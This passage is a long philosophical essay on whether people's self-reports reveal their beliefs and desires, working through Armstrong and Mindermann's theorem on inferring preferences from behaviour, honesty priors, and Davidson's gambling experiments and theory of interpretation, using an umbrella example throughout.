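# Whether what people say about their goals and beliefs settles what they want and believe

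## Why actions alone do not show what someone believes and wants

People ordinarily explain what someone did by what she believed and wanted. If Ana takes an umbrella when she leaves her flat, the obvious explanation is that she expects rain and wants to stay dry. But other beliefs and wants could also lead her to take it, and an onlooker sees only that she took it. The onlooker can ask her why, but philosophers, economists and computer scientists disagree about whether her answer shows which explanation is true or is another action that needs explaining as much as the first.

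Three different explanations would each fully account for what the onlooker saw Ana do. She may think rain is likely, want to stay dry, and sensibly take the umbrella. She may expect a fine day and sensibly take the umbrella because she wants to return it to the colleague who lent it to her. Or she may expect a fine day and want to carry as little as possible, but take the umbrella from the hook by the door out of habit. The best way to help her depends on which explanation is true. If she is worried about getting wet, a lift to work would suit her. If she is returning the umbrella, she needs to find her colleague, and if she took it out of habit, she would be glad if someone pointed out that she was carrying it.

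Dietrich and List (2016), in *Mentalism versus behaviourism in economics*, describe beliefs as states that represent the world from a person's point of view, and preferences as states that motivate her to act. "Desire" here covers preferences, wishes and goals. Rationality connects beliefs and desires to an act. On the standard account in economics, an act is rational, at least in simple cases, if it has the highest expected utility of the acts open to the person. Expected utility is calculated by weighting how good each possible outcome would be for her by how probable she thinks it is, then adding the results. Ana is rational in this sense under the rain and loan explanations, but not under the habit explanation.

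Dietrich and List define underdetermination as the situation in which two or more theories agree about everything observable but contradict each other about something unobservable. Belief-desire underdetermination is the special case in which different combinations of beliefs, desires and rationality explain the same behaviour equally well. Some of it is harmless. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) gives the example of an office worker who says that a forgotten keycard is at home. The worker might believe that it is on the bed, in a cupboard, or on a flat surface somewhere. Many such beliefs would predict the same behaviour, and there may be no fact about which one the worker has. It matters less which of these the worker believes than whether Ana expects rain.

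### Three ambiguities

Take belief against desire, and assume for now that Ana is rational. Suppose she puts the probability of rain at p, that a soaking would cost her w, and that carrying the umbrella costs her c whatever the weather. She takes it if

p × w > c

and someone who sees her take it learns that this inequality holds, and no more. It holds if she is nearly certain of rain (p = 0.9) and minds a soaking only a little more than the carrying (w = 1.2c). It also holds if she thinks rain unlikely (p = 0.1) and would hate to get wet (w = 11c).

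Someone who leaves their umbrella behind may still expect rain. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Functionalism* (2004) describes a man called Gene who believes it is going to rain but takes neither raincoat nor umbrella, because he enjoys singing in the rain. Cases like Gene's were a problem for logical behaviourism, the doctrine that a statement about someone's mind means the same as a statement about how that person is disposed to behave. No particular behaviour goes with expecting rain, because what someone does about the rain depends on what else they want.

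When people explain someone's actions, they usually already know something about what that person believes or wants, so it is easy to miss that the actions alone would not show it. In an example from the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Propositional Attitudes*, Jay wants to avoid Sally and has just heard that she will be at a party. Anyone who knows this can predict that Jay will stay away, but the prediction depends on already knowing what Jay wants. Someone who knew only that Jay spent the evening at home could not infer that Jay was avoiding Sally.

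Watching Ana for longer does narrow down the explanations, as long as she stays rational. If she takes the umbrella on every morning with a bad forecast and on no others, we can rule out the loan explanation. Dietrich and List describe the ideal case, in which a person chooses among options with no risk or uncertainty and her choices meet all the usual conditions of consistency. Exactly one ranking of the options then fits her choices. Economists call a preference inferred this way, from choices and an assumption of rationality, a revealed preference. The inference depends heavily on that assumption, which people often violate.

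An action may reflect what a person wants or a mistake in pursuing it. Filan (2020), introducing a podcast interview with the computer scientist Rohin Shah, noted that people are not optimal at achieving their goals, so an observer who assumes they are will misjudge what they want, and that the observer cannot simply correct for this because nobody knows exactly how people fall short.

A common compromise supposes that people choose noisily, and do a thing more often the better it is for them. In the version that Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe, the probability of an act is proportional to the exponential of its value. For Ana's umbrella that comes to

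P(take) = 1 / (1 + e^(−βv))

where v is how much better off she is, by her own lights, with the umbrella than without it, and β is how faithfully her choices follow her preferences. Say she takes it on 88 per cent of mornings. Then βv is about 2, and the mornings fix only the product. β = 1 with v = 2 fits, and so does β = 4 with v = 0.5. Those two differ only in the unit for measuring Ana's wants, and most economists, as Dietrich and List note, attach no meaning to such a difference. But β = −1 with v = −2 fits as well, and it describes a woman who would rather leave the umbrella at home and mostly does the opposite of what she would like.

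Nobody would believe that about Ana, but what she does in the mornings does not rule it out. Armstrong and Mindermann proved more generally that if an observer assumes nothing about how rational a person is, even complete knowledge of what she would do in every situation is compatible with her wanting anything at all.

Perverse people are rare, but habitual errors are common and cause more trouble in practice. Unlike random slips, they don't average out over many mornings. An observer who treats all of Ana's lapses as random, and who sees her carry an umbrella on a hundred fine days, will conclude that she likes carrying umbrellas. The observer lacks a way to separate what Christiano, in *The easy goal inference problem is still hard*, calls the "good" part of human decisions from the "bad" part. Whether an action is a good decision depends on what the person wants, which is what the observer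 is trying to find out.

When Ana speaks, an onlooker also has to work out what her words mean. Suppose she steps out into a fine mist and says, "It's raining." She may count mist as rain and be right about the weather. Or she may mean by "raining" what her neighbours mean, and wrongly think that drops are falling. The onlooker can't work out what she believes without knowing what she means, or the reverse. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation* explains that this interdependence is central to the philosopher Donald Davidson's account of interpretation. Neighbours who share a mother tongue rarely notice the ambiguity, though what people mean by "likely", "soon" and "I'd quite like to" still varies a good deal.

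### Four kinds of self-report

A self-report is a person's own statement of what she believes, wants, intends or acted for. Ana reports a belief when she says "I think it's going to rain", a desire when she says "I hate getting wet", an intention when she says "I'm going to walk to the station", and a reason when she says "I took an umbrella because of the forecast". Believing, wanting and intending are different attitudes that people can take to the same proposition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that what one person hopes, another might fear or intend. We have no reason to expect Ana to report all of these equally reliably.

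When she says what she believes about the weather, others can look at the sky to check whether she is right, but they have to see whether she also moves the picnic indoors to tell whether she believes what she said. When she says what she wants, others have no such outside fact to check. If she says that she hates getting wet and then walks out uncovered into a downpour, either her statement was false or she is acting badly by her own standards, and her behavior again doesn't show which.

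An intention is to act at a particular time, so we can check whether Ana walks to the station. If she doesn't, she may have changed her mind rather than misreported her intention. The philosopher G.E.M. Anscombe also held that action requires the agent to have a distinctive kind of awareness. *Davidson on Practical Knowledge* (Hunter, 2015) compares this view with Davidson's. If Anscombe was right, Ana knows what she is doing in a way that no onlooker can. It is less clear how far this knowledge would extend to her plans for next week.

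People claim more when they report a reason for acting than when they report a belief or a desire. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Donald Davidson* describes his notion of a primary reason as a belief paired with a desire, in the light of which the person acts. Suppose Ana expects rain and wants to stay dry, but took the umbrella out of habit, without thinking about either. Her reports of her belief and her desire would be true, but "I took it because of the forecast" would be false, though she could say it in good faith.

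### In principle and in practice

Two questions about self-reports are easy to confuse. The first is whether they can in principle settle what a person believes and wants, without further assumptions. The second is whether they improve an observer's guesses, given the assumptions people ordinarily make about one another. Even if the answer to the first is no, the answer to the second can be a clear yes.

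How much a remark should change an onlooker's mind depends on what the onlooker assumes about the speaker's goals. Suppose an onlooker finds the rain explanation and the loan explanation equally likely, and Ana says, "I think it's going to rain." If the onlooker assumes that she would say so nine times in ten when she believed it and one time in ten when she did not, Bayes' rule raises the probability of the rain explanation from 50 per cent to 90. If Ana is embarrassed about having kept her colleague's umbrella for a year and would talk about the weather either way, the probability should stay at 50 per cent. If she enjoys misleading people, and the two rates are reversed, it drops to 10 per cent. *AutoToM* (2025), a program that infers mental states, is instructed to treat an utterance as likely to match the speaker's belief if the speaker's goal is to help, but not if the goal is to hinder.

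The philosopher David Lewis made the usual assumption explicit. His principle of truthfulness, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports it, has the interpreter treat a speaker as willing to assert only what he takes to be very probably true. People constantly assume this about one another, and it usually works well enough. Even W.V.O. Quine, who argued that no fact makes one translation of a sentence the correct one, accepted that translation is possible in practice. Armstrong and Mindermann make a similar concession about wants and errors. People often agree when they judge others irrational, so they must share "normative assumptions", which favour one account of a person's wants and rationality over another that predicts the same behaviour. It would also be odd to demand certainty only about minds. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Functionalism* points out that people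 regularly gain knowledge by inference, and that there is no special reason to think inferences about minds are worse than others.

Those who regard self-reports as direct evidence of beliefs and desires can appeal to what philosophers call first-person authority. People know what they believe and mean in a way that no one else does, so asking them provides evidence that no one else can give. Dietrich and List make a more cautious case for using self-reports in economics. The economists Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer had argued in 2008 that only choices should count as evidence in testing an economic theory. Dietrich and List reply that the range of what sciences can observe keeps growing, and that economists need not exclude what people say.

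Dietrich and List use an example from the economist Amartya Sen. A dinner guest who would take the larger apple at home is offered a large, a medium and a small one, and takes the medium. When the large apple is gone, the same guest takes the small one. No single ranking of the apples explains both choices, since the guest chooses the medium apple over the small one the first time and the small one over the medium the second. The guest may be following a rule of politeness, seeking the host's approval, or acting on complicated preferences about eating apples in company. All three explanations fit the choices, but Dietrich and List argue that they lead to different predictions about what the guest would say if one could get a truthful response.

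The opposing answer starts from that "if". It holds that a report is another act, produced by the same unknown beliefs, wants and failings that moved Ana's hand. *Normative assumptions*, an essay on how to define human values, considers the proposal to ask people what they value and then filter out the lies and biases with a database of labelled falsehoods. Somebody has to supply the labels, which are also human statements. People who label their own statements may mislead again, and if others do the labelling, some people's biases are used to test for other people's. This view can grant that Ana has beliefs and wants, unlike the old behaviourism of the linguist Leonard Bloomfield, who hoped to show that a speaker has no ideas and that the noise is enough. It denies only that anyone can work out her beliefs and wants from her words without first assuming something about how she comes to say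 what she says.

The umbrella example supports this second view in principle, because both onlookers heard the same sentence, yet one moved to 90 per cent and the other stayed at 50. First-person authority does not help, because Ana may know exactly what she believes and say something else. The practical question is much more open. *Normative assumptions* allows that a definition of human values built from very many human answers would not be completely useless, though it would probably fail badly in unusual cases.

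A system that learns about people from their text faces the same problem with less evidence, since it reads what they say but seldom sees what they do. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) propose storing most text as records that someone claimed something, not as facts. They class people's intentions, thoughts and beliefs as unobservable, so the system can generally only infer their probability. Even with that rule, it is easy to treat what someone said as what he thinks. At one point they turn the sentence "Red is the best color" into a record that a speaker said it, and at another into the statement that he prefers red to other colours. The system could observe that he said it, but it can infer the preference only by assuming that he meant it.

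## The formal argument that speech is only more behaviour

Armstrong and Mindermann proved that a person's behaviour is consistent with any set of wants unless the observer assumes something about how rational the person is. The proof comes from work on inverse reinforcement learning, in which a computer program is used to infer what someone wants from how they act. Their paper hardly mentions speech, but the proof applies to any kind of behaviour, so it covers speech too.

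### Planners and rewards

Their model has a world of states. In each state the person picks one of a fixed list of actions, and the world moves on, with some probability, to another state. The person's policy is the complete list of what she would do in every state. A reward function gives each action in each state a number between −1 and 1, and stands for what she wants. A planner is a function that takes a reward function as its input and returns a policy. It stands for whatever lies between her wants and her conduct, which includes reasoning, biases, forgetfulness and (because the model has no separate place for them) false beliefs. Write p for the planner, R for the reward and π for the policy. The pair (p, R) is compatible with the policy if

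p(R) = π

and the observer's job is to find the right compatible pair. Armstrong and Mindermann give the observer complete knowledge of the policy, which no real observer has, so nobody can blame the result on a shortage of data.

Their first theorem is that for any policy π and any reward function R, some planner p makes the two compatible, meaning that p(R) = π. To prove this, let p be the planner that returns π whatever reward function it is given.

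The theorem is about what behaviour can rule out, and behaviour can't rule out the planner in the proof, whose wants make no difference to what she does. Hardly anyone believes that people are like that, but anyone who dismisses such a planner does so on other grounds and has to say what they are. A cautious helper can't hedge against its ignorance either. Armstrong and Mindermann borrow a result from Everitt and colleagues' study of agents that receive corrupted reward signals, which shows that whatever the helper does, there is some reward function under which it falls short of the best by at least half of the largest shortfall possible.

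An action in the model can be an utterance. A state can also contain the whole history up to that point, as the paper notes. For example, "Ana has picked up her umbrella on a fine morning and a neighbour has asked her why" is a state, and "I'm giving it back to someone" is an action she may take in it. Her policy already includes her answer to every question anyone could ask her, in any order, drunk or sober, including questions about her earlier answers. In this model, her answers are therefore part of her behaviour, although people tend to think of asking as a way to find out what lies behind it. Every reward function is compatible with those answers.

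The model also doesn't represent what words mean. It treats Ana's saying "I hate getting wet" as an action, just like picking up the umbrella. An interpreter who adds a rule such as Lewis's principle of truthfulness is assuming that Ana's planner produces sentences she takes to be true.

### Whether the simplest explanation is the right one

Scientists often choose the simplest of several explanations that fit the same data. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that this doesn't work for inferring what people want from what they do. They start with three pairs, each combining a reward function with a planner that turns rewards into actions. These pairs, which they call degenerate, can fit any policy. Suppose Ana carries her umbrella on wet mornings and says, if someone asks, that she hates getting wet. In the first pair, the reward is zero everywhere, so she wants nothing, and the planner makes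 her carry the umbrella and say the words regardless. In the second, her reward is 1 for whatever she in fact does in each state and 0 for anything else, and she always takes the action with the highest immediate reward. When someone asks, what she wants is to say "I hate getting wet". The third pair reverses the signs in the second, so she would rather do anything except what she does, but she always takes the action with the lowest immediate reward.

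The same reversal works on a perfectly sensible account of her. Define −p as the planner that does with any reward what p would do with its negative. Then

(−p)(−R) = p(R) = π

Most people would say that Ana dislikes rain and plans fairly well, with the odd lapse. On the opposite account, she loves getting wet but plans so consistently against that desire that she nearly always stays dry. Both accounts fit everything she does with umbrellas and everything she says.

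The paper measures simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that outputs a description of the thing. A very short program can turn a compatible pair into the policy by applying the planner to the reward. Another very short program can turn the policy into any of the three degenerate pairs. So none of the degenerate pairs can be much more complex than the simplest compatible pair. The mirror image of a sensible account differs from the original by only two minus signs, so it is about as complex.

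Armstrong and Mindermann prove both of these statements for any programming language in which those short programs are in fact short. They can't prove them for every language, because someone could design one in which a single character stands for the sensible account. They only conjecture that the sensible account is more complex than the degenerate ones (Conjecture 9), and they call the arguments for this "mostly qualitative".

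One of those arguments is that a sensible account has to contain many numbers. In a well-known experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. An account that separates wants from errors has to include the size of the error in each case and for each person. The degenerate accounts need no such numbers, because Ana is never mistaken on the first two and always mistaken on the third.

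Another argument is that people disagree about what is rational, and a sensible account has to take a side. Americans and Indians gave systematically different explanations of the same conduct. People within one culture disagree too, as Slovic and Tversky found, and the order of questions can change what a single person says about his own values. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that we can't simply use people's own assessments of their rationality, because a different history would have produced different assessments. They add that philosophers and economists have long looked for a simple method without finding one.

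These arguments make it plausible that the sensible account is complicated. But the conjecture requires it to be more complicated than the degenerate accounts, which have to contain Ana's whole policy, and people's conduct is complicated too. If Ana's brain does work by something like wants and fallible planning, the shortest program that reproduces her conduct might compute it from those wants. The degenerate accounts would then be slightly longer than the sensible one. Under a prior that halves an account's probability for each extra bit of length, an account only ten bits longer would be about a thousand times less probable. So simplicity may count more against the degenerate accounts than the paper allows.

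The mirror image is harder to rule out. Its complexity stays close to the original's whether or not the conjecture is true, and in a language that happened to have "minimise" as its basic instruction, the sensible pair might be the one that needs the extra minus signs. Changing the measure of simplicity doesn't obviously help. The paper considers measures that also count running time, but these don't rule out the degenerate pairs once the pairs are slightly adjusted. Some people have suggested requiring the planner and the reward to be about equally complex, which would exclude the three standard cases. But one can divide the states into two sets, treat Ana as indifferent in one and as perfectly maximising a reward for her own conduct in the other, and so split the complexity between planner and reward in whatever proportion the rule requires.

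### The sword and the phone

In a simple example from Armstrong's essay on regret, *Normative assumptions*, a man is equally likely to receive a sword or an iPhone. He can then say either "I'm happy with my gift" or "I'm unhappy with my gift". We observe that he says he is happy after receiving the sword and unhappy after receiving the phone.

Four numbers describe what he wants, and any of them may be negative. α is how much better it is for him to get the sword than the phone. β is how much better it is for him to say "happy" than "unhappy", whatever the gift. γ is added to the value of saying "happy" only if he gets the sword, and δ only if he gets the phone. The sentences are acts with no built-in meaning.

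If he is fully rational, he says "happy" after the sword only if that is at least as good for him as saying "unhappy", so β + γ ≥ 0. Saying "unhappy" after the phone requires β + δ ≤ 0. Together these give

γ ≥ −β ≥ δ

If he is fully anti-rational, he always does the worse thing, and both inequalities turn round:

γ ≤ −β ≤ δ

α appears in neither line, because the man doesn't choose the gift and its value doesn't affect which sentence is worth saying. With β = 0, γ = 1 and δ = −1, a rational man says exactly what we heard whether α = 1 or α = −1. If α = −1, he would have preferred the phone, and simply likes saying "happy" when he is holding a sword.

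Most people would protest that he obviously prefers the sword, because he said so. They are making the normative assumption that expressions of regret are accurate. This assumption adds the condition α ≥ 0 to both lines, which lets us conclude that he values the sword at least as much as the phone.

We still can't conclude that he is rational. Take α = 1, β = 0, γ = −1 and δ = 1, and suppose he is anti-rational, so he always chooses the worse of his two options. He wants the sword, but he would like to mislead us by saying that he is unhappy when he gets it and happy when he gets the phone. Because he chooses the worse option, he tells the truth both times. A friend who only needs to know which present to buy can ignore this possibility, but one who later takes his purchases as a guide to what he likes might get his preferences backwards.

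Letting him influence the gift would help. If he tries to get the sword and then says he wanted it, he looks rational, and if he avoids the sword and then says he wanted it, he looks anti-rational. A sceptic can suppose that he is rational about getting things and anti-rational about talking, or the reverse. But these mixed planners are more complicated, which starts to count against them over many varied trials. So given one assumption about speech, ordinary evidence can settle much of what is still uncertain.

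The assumption is false as it stands. People who unwrap a present in front of a beloved but formal relative often say they are happy with it, whatever it is. Stated regret is accurate only in some contexts, and Armstrong admits that adding complicated exceptions to the rule undoes much of what its simplicity had achieved.

### Asking whether an answer was honest

One way to learn the exceptions is to ask about them, for example by asking someone whether they were being honest when they thanked their aunt. Armstrong thinks such questions could be useful, because if we assume the answers are correct, we get a more detailed picture of when regret is genuine. But we still need an assumption, for the same reason that we need one with a database of labelled falsehoods. The companion essay that discusses the database, also called *Normative assumptions*, gives the example of someone who says "I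 am not racist" and then "I am telling the truth in the previous statement". In the model, each follow-up question is one more state and each answer one more action, so the policy already contained them all. The regress stops when someone decides to accept the answers at some level as true, and no further answer can justify that decision.

Armstrong suggests that people decide whether behaviour is rational or biased by drawing on emotions and on stories about what matters to a person. Someone who has just heard a high but irrelevant number will offer more for a product, and almost everybody calls this a bias. Armstrong would call the higher offer perfectly rational if the seller had instead prompted it by complimenting the buyer in a broadcast to the whole world, and something between biased and rational if the compliments were private. The buyer's conduct changes in the same way each time.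 We judge the cases differently because of our views about whether people care about numbers, flattery and public reputation, and we didn't get those views from the conduct.

Since no observation supports normative assumptions, he treats them as part of the definition of what a person wants rather than as discoveries, and asks only whether the definition is a good one by our own judgement. A reader objected that this seems to assume moral anti-realism, the view that there are no moral facts to discover. Whether or not it does, his view goes beyond what the theorem shows. The theorem shows that behaviour alone does not determine what Ana wants, but she may still want something definite. If she does want to stay dry, then "her regrets are accurate" is true or false of her, even if nobody could check it just by watching and listening.

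### How much a report can teach

Real observers seldom start with no assumptions. They think a speaker is probably honest, and want to know how much they can then infer about the speaker's goals and beliefs.

Suppose a speaker wants either A or B, and an observer gives each a probability of 1/2. The speaker is either truthful, in which case she names what she wants 90 per cent of the time, or contrary, in which case she names it 10 per cent of the time. The observer gives a probability of 0.8 that she is truthful, and then she says "A".

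If she wants A, the probability that she says "A" is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74. If she wants B, it is 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.26. The observer initially considered A and B equally likely, so hearing her say "A" should raise the observer's probability that she wants A from 0.5 to 0.74.

Now suppose she keeps saying it, and that her slips on different occasions are independent. After n reports of "A" in a row,

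P(A) = (0.8 × 9ⁿ + 0.2) / (9ⁿ + 1)

which is 0.74 after one report, 0.793 after two and 0.799 after three. It creeps up towards 0.8 and never passes it. Two explanations survive all this talk: she is truthful and wants A, or she is contrary and wants B. Both predict that she will say "A" nine times in ten, so no run of reports can favour one over the other, and the odds between them stay at 4 to 1, where the observer's prior put them. Repetition only gets rid of the chance that she slipped. It teaches the observer nothing about her honesty, which stays at exactly 0.8 whatever she says.

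The prior on honesty therefore matters far more than how much she says. If the observer thinks the two types equally likely, the probability of A is 0.5 however many reports she makes. If the observer is 99 per cent sure that she is truthful, a single report raises it to 0.89, which is higher than any number of reports could raise it if the observer were only 80 per cent sure.

The example is unrealistically neat because the contrary type misnames her wants exactly as often as the truthful type names them correctly. If contrary people misnamed their wants only 80 per cent of the time, the observer could become nearly certain that a speaker who said "A" on 90 per cent of several hundred occasions was truthful and wanted A. But the observer would have to know how contrary people talk, and could not have learned that from her own reports.

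An observer could also test her honesty on matters that anyone can check, such as the weather. In *Using lying to detect human values*, Armstrong similarly proposes training a machine to spot lies about facts, then giving it people's statements about what they value. He thinks this might work because people's values feel like facts to them, so lying about either triggers the same responses. He says this requires a normative assumption, that the two kinds of lying resemble each other. Someone who is truthful about the weather but contrary about her wants would pass every test on the weather. A reader also commented that most people who claim values they plainly lack believe what they are saying, so there might be no signs of lying to detect.

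### Replies to the argument

People do find out what others want, often just by asking, so we should be suspicious of an argument that seems to imply they can't. Armstrong discusses this in *Poker example*, which he credits to Xavier O'Rourke. Alice has a very strong poker hand that only one possible holding of Bob's could beat, but Bob has been playing with great confidence. She can call or fold. She may want the money, or she may want Bob and think that he will be more receptive to her later in the evening if he wins. She may go by the odds and expect to win, or go by Bob's manner and expect to lose. If she calls, either she wants the money and expects to win, or she wants Bob and expects to lose. If she folds, either she wants the money and expects to lose, or she wants Bob and expects to win. Her choice narrows down the combinations of belief and desire but doesn't settle either one.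 Armstrong doubts that asking her would help much, since people have strong motives to mislead one another about sex and poker, and might also bluff by telling the truth.

But we could also see how Alice responds when Bob flirts with her, what she confesses to her closest friends, and what she does if she catches sight of his cards. *Figuring out what Alice wants* grants that such evidence would normally settle the question. Armstrong argues that it does so because we interpret flirting and confessions with assumptions that nearly all human beings share. Without those assumptions, there could be an Alice who wants Bob but behaves everywhere, even in her confessions, exactly like an Alice who wants money, though she wouldn't be human as we understand it. Armstrong describes the problem of learning what people want as "impossible in theory, but doable in practice".

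This concession covers almost everything that matters in daily life. It also affects how we should interpret the evidence that people read one another well. We usually think we have read someone correctly because we predicted what she did next or because she agreed with our account of her. But a mirror-image account would have predicted the same thing, and her agreement is another self-report. Our successes therefore show that we share assumptions that work well for prediction, but can't by themselves show that those assumptions are true. Talk is still very useful to people who share them. In an exchange about *Some Comments on Stuart Armstrong's "Research Agenda v0.9"*, one reader remarked that travellers learn the values of foreigners reasonably well if they make an honest effort. Its author replied that a traveller who saw only a little of the foreigners' behaviour and couldn't talk to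 them about their values would probably do a lot worse.

Armstrong's practical plan is to extract the assumptions people already use to interpret one another and give them to a machine. A critic in the discussion of *Figuring out what Alice wants* objected that these assumptions are as hard to identify from behaviour as what people want. Armstrong agreed that extracting them is no easier, but he thought neither task was hopeless and pointed out that someone who has the assumptions can apply them to anybody.

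A reader commenting on Armstrong's informal account of the theorem argued that a few obvious constraints would be enough. He described going to the kitchen, picking up a knife and making a sandwich, when he could have stabbed himself in the gut. Since the anti-rational account implies that he wanted to stab himself, he concluded that we can reject it. Armstrong replied that particular accounts are easy to exclude, but the space of possible wants is so large that many bad candidates remain, a good number of them simpler than the right one. He thinks that by the time we have added enough constraints, we have more or less written down the answer by hand. The sandwich test also relies on a normative assumption, though a very safe one, that the man didn't want to stab himself.

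One might also object that this problem affects all induction. No finite body of data singles out one theory without some prior preference among theories, and nobody concludes that physics is impossible. In *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, Armstrong responds with a joke theory in which tiny invisible angels push particles around exactly as general relativity says they should move. Many rival theories fit the data so far but may differ in their predictions, so later evidence can decide between them. The angel theory will always make the same predictions as general relativity, so no evidence can change their relative probability. That does no harm, because anyone who wants predictions can use either theory. Two accounts of what a person wants can also make the same predictions forever, but it matters a great deal which one we act on. A reader of the essay gives the example of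 someone who drinks a lot of coffee. If he wants it, we should bring him a cup, but if he wishes he drank less and can't wake up without it, we should help him cut down. The same reader imagines a machine that concludes that people want heroin, because those who try it go on to act as if they wanted it, and that everyone else is making a mistake in not trying it.

Another reader pointed out that the choice between Einstein and the angels would matter to someone who cared about angels. That seems right, and it suggests that the contrast depends on what we need to know, not on whether the subject is physics or psychology. With particles we usually need only the predictions, but to help someone we need to know about the hidden part. In the honesty example, reports can change some prior odds but not others. An observer who was certain the speaker was truthful, and who began by thinking B nine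 times as likely as A, would favour A after two reports of "A". But no number of reports would shift the odds of 4 to 1 between the truthful speaker who wants A and the contrary one who wants B.

The theorem is about policies, so it leaves room for evidence other than behaviour. Two people could have the same policy but different mental processes. In their own version of the poker example, Armstrong and Mindermann write two short programs for Alice. One estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if the chance is above a half. The other estimates it from Bob's behaviour and calls if the chance is below a half. Both programs call in this hand, but anyone who could read them would say that the first Alice wants money and the second wants Bob.

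That conclusion depends on the names of the variables. The programmer has labelled one quantity as the probability of winning, but neurons don't come with labels. In *Figuring out what Alice wants, part II*, Armstrong considers when we could read part of the program as an estimate of whether Alice's cards beat Bob's. It would help if that part corrected itself each time Bob's cards were revealed, or if its value rose when Alice's cards were better. He thinks that only a few interpretations make sense if the structure is rich enough and well connected to the outside world, and that brain scans can partly give us the same kind of access to people.

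In his informal account of the theorem, he seemed to rule this out. He supposed that we had observed a person thoroughly, including her brain wiring, and wrote that once we knew her policy perfectly, there was nothing more to learn from observing her. His example was an agent whose entire program is to press one button, switch to a second when an outsider presses a third, and switch back when the outsider presses the third again. The agent may want to press the first button, and the outsider is overriding its will. It may want to press the second, and the outsider is releasing it from a constraint. Or it may always be rational, and the outsider is changing what it enjoys. Reading the program doesn't help, because an agent this simple has nothing inside it that could make one of these descriptions better than the others. A human brain contains far more, so the example doesn't show that looking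 inside a person would be equally useless.

Even so, we would need to know which structures in a person's brain count as that person's wants. If Alice has a detailed model of Bob, her brain also represents Bob's likes and dislikes, and we would have to avoid attributing those to her when we read a scan. The critic who raised this difficulty also predicted that most neuroscientists would not expect to manage the task within ten years. If it ever became possible, a scan could give us evidence for what a speaker says that isn't just more talk. Suppose a scan showed that the same part of Alice's brain produced both her decision to call and the words "I want the money". That would support what she said, provided we could also tell that this part represented what she wanted and not what she would like Bob to hear.

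## Interpreting a person's words and attitudes together

A listener can't learn what Ana wants from a remark such as "I hate getting wet" without knowing what her words mean. Armstrong and Mindermann's model leaves meanings out, so anyone who wants to use her answers as reports has to work out what she means as well as what she believes and wants. Donald Davidson came to think that nobody can settle a person's meanings, beliefs or desires without the other two. He reached that view partly through gambling experiments he helped run at Stanford in the 1950s.

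### Gambling for small change

Davidson, Siegel and Suppes (1955), in *Some Experiments and Related Theory on the Measurement of Utility*, tried to measure separately how likely a person thinks an event is and how much she values its possible consequences. An earlier experiment by Mosteller and Nogee had not separated the two. Suppose a man doesn't care whether he takes a bet on a coin that wins him 10 cents or loses him 5. He may think the coin is fair and mind losing 5 cents as much as he would enjoy winning 10. Or he may value money strictly by the amount and think his chance of winning is only one in three. Mosteller and Nogee assumed that their subjects' beliefs matched the true odds, and used the bets to calculate how much the subjects valued money. As they recognised, one could about as plausibly assume that the subjects valued money strictly by the amount, and calculate their beliefs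 from the same bets.

The Cambridge philosopher Frank Ramsey had sketched a solution in the 1920s. It starts with finding an event that the person thinks is exactly as likely as not. The experimenter offers him a choice between two bets. The first pays him 13 cents if the event happens and loses him 7 if it doesn't, and the second swaps those results. He would choose the first if he thought the event more likely than not, and the second if he thought it less likely. If he is indifferent, he must give the event a probability of one half, and the experimenter has learned this without knowing how much he values either sum. The Stanford experimenters used the roll of a die marked with nonsense syllables such as ZOJ and ZEJ.

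Values come next. The experimenters gave losing 4 cents a value of −1 and winning 6 cents a value of 1. They then looked for an amount c that made the subject indifferent between losing 4 cents for certain and an even chance of winning 6 cents or getting c. At that point

½ × 1 + ½ × u(c) = −1

so u(c), the value of c, is −3. For one subject c was a loss of between 10 and 11 cents. It would have been a loss of 14 cents if that subject had valued money strictly by the amount.

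In this way the experimenters found six sums at equal steps of value, then offered further bets to check that the steps were equal. Fifteen of the nineteen subjects passed. Seven of the fifteen went on to bet on an event with a true chance of one in four. Five of those gave consistent answers, though four of the five put the chance a little too low. So for most of these people, the experimenters could use choices to separate belief from desire, once they assumed that the subjects were maximising expected utility. The method did not work for the four who failed. Two of them disliked gambling with their pay, and the other two were tense, asked for advice and seemed to know that they were choosing erratically.

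The experimenters also brought eight subjects back and compared 48 pairs of measurements. Only six were incompatible, and four of those came from one foreign student. Davidson and colleagues noted that he had some difficulty with the language and that this might have affected his behaviour. His values may have changed between sessions, or he may have understood the offers differently the second time, and his choices don't show which.

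Meanwhile, the psychologist Ward Edwards was testing whether the wording of a bet affected what people chose. According to Argumenta's *One Hundred Years of Donald Davidson* (2017), Edwards put the losses before the gains without changing the bet, and called any resulting shift the "wording effect". Davidson took up the point about twenty years later. By then he thought decision theory, as the Stanford group had interpreted it, was "eminently testable, and palpably false". An experimenter has to describe complicated bets in words, and people can respond quite differently to two descriptions of what the experimenter regards as the same bet.

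Davidson and Marschak (1958) observed in *Experimental Tests of a Stochastic Decision Theory* that people don't always repeat a choice, even when nothing relevant seems to have changed. A subject who switches after a change of wording may therefore just be wavering. He may also have inconsistent wants, or he may have taken the two descriptions for two different bets, in which case his choices are consistent. An experimenter who assumes that he and the subject mean the same things by their words has ruled out the last possibility without evidence.

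### Davidson's unified theory

Whether a person holds a sentence true depends both on what she believes and on what she takes the sentence to mean, as with Ana's "It's raining" in a fine mist. Finding out which sentences she holds true is therefore not enough on its own to establish what they mean to her before we know what she believes.

Davidson set out his solution in a 1980 essay, reprinted in *Problems of Rationality* (2004). He starts only with evidence about which of two sentences a person would rather have true. An interpreter can in principle know that Ana would rather have one sentence true than another without knowing what either means. Her preference depends on what the sentences mean to her, how likely she thinks they are to be true, and how much she would like what they describe, so it is evidence about all three.

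Ramsey's method won't work on this evidence as it stands, because nobody can tell that a sentence offers a bet before understanding a good deal of the language. Davidson turned to the decision theorist Richard Jeffrey, who had shown how to extract probabilities and values from preferences among propositions, without using bets. Write des(s) for how much Ana would like s to be true, and give a value of 0 to logical truths such as "either it will rain or it won't", since she can hardly care whether those are true. Jeffrey's theory then requires that

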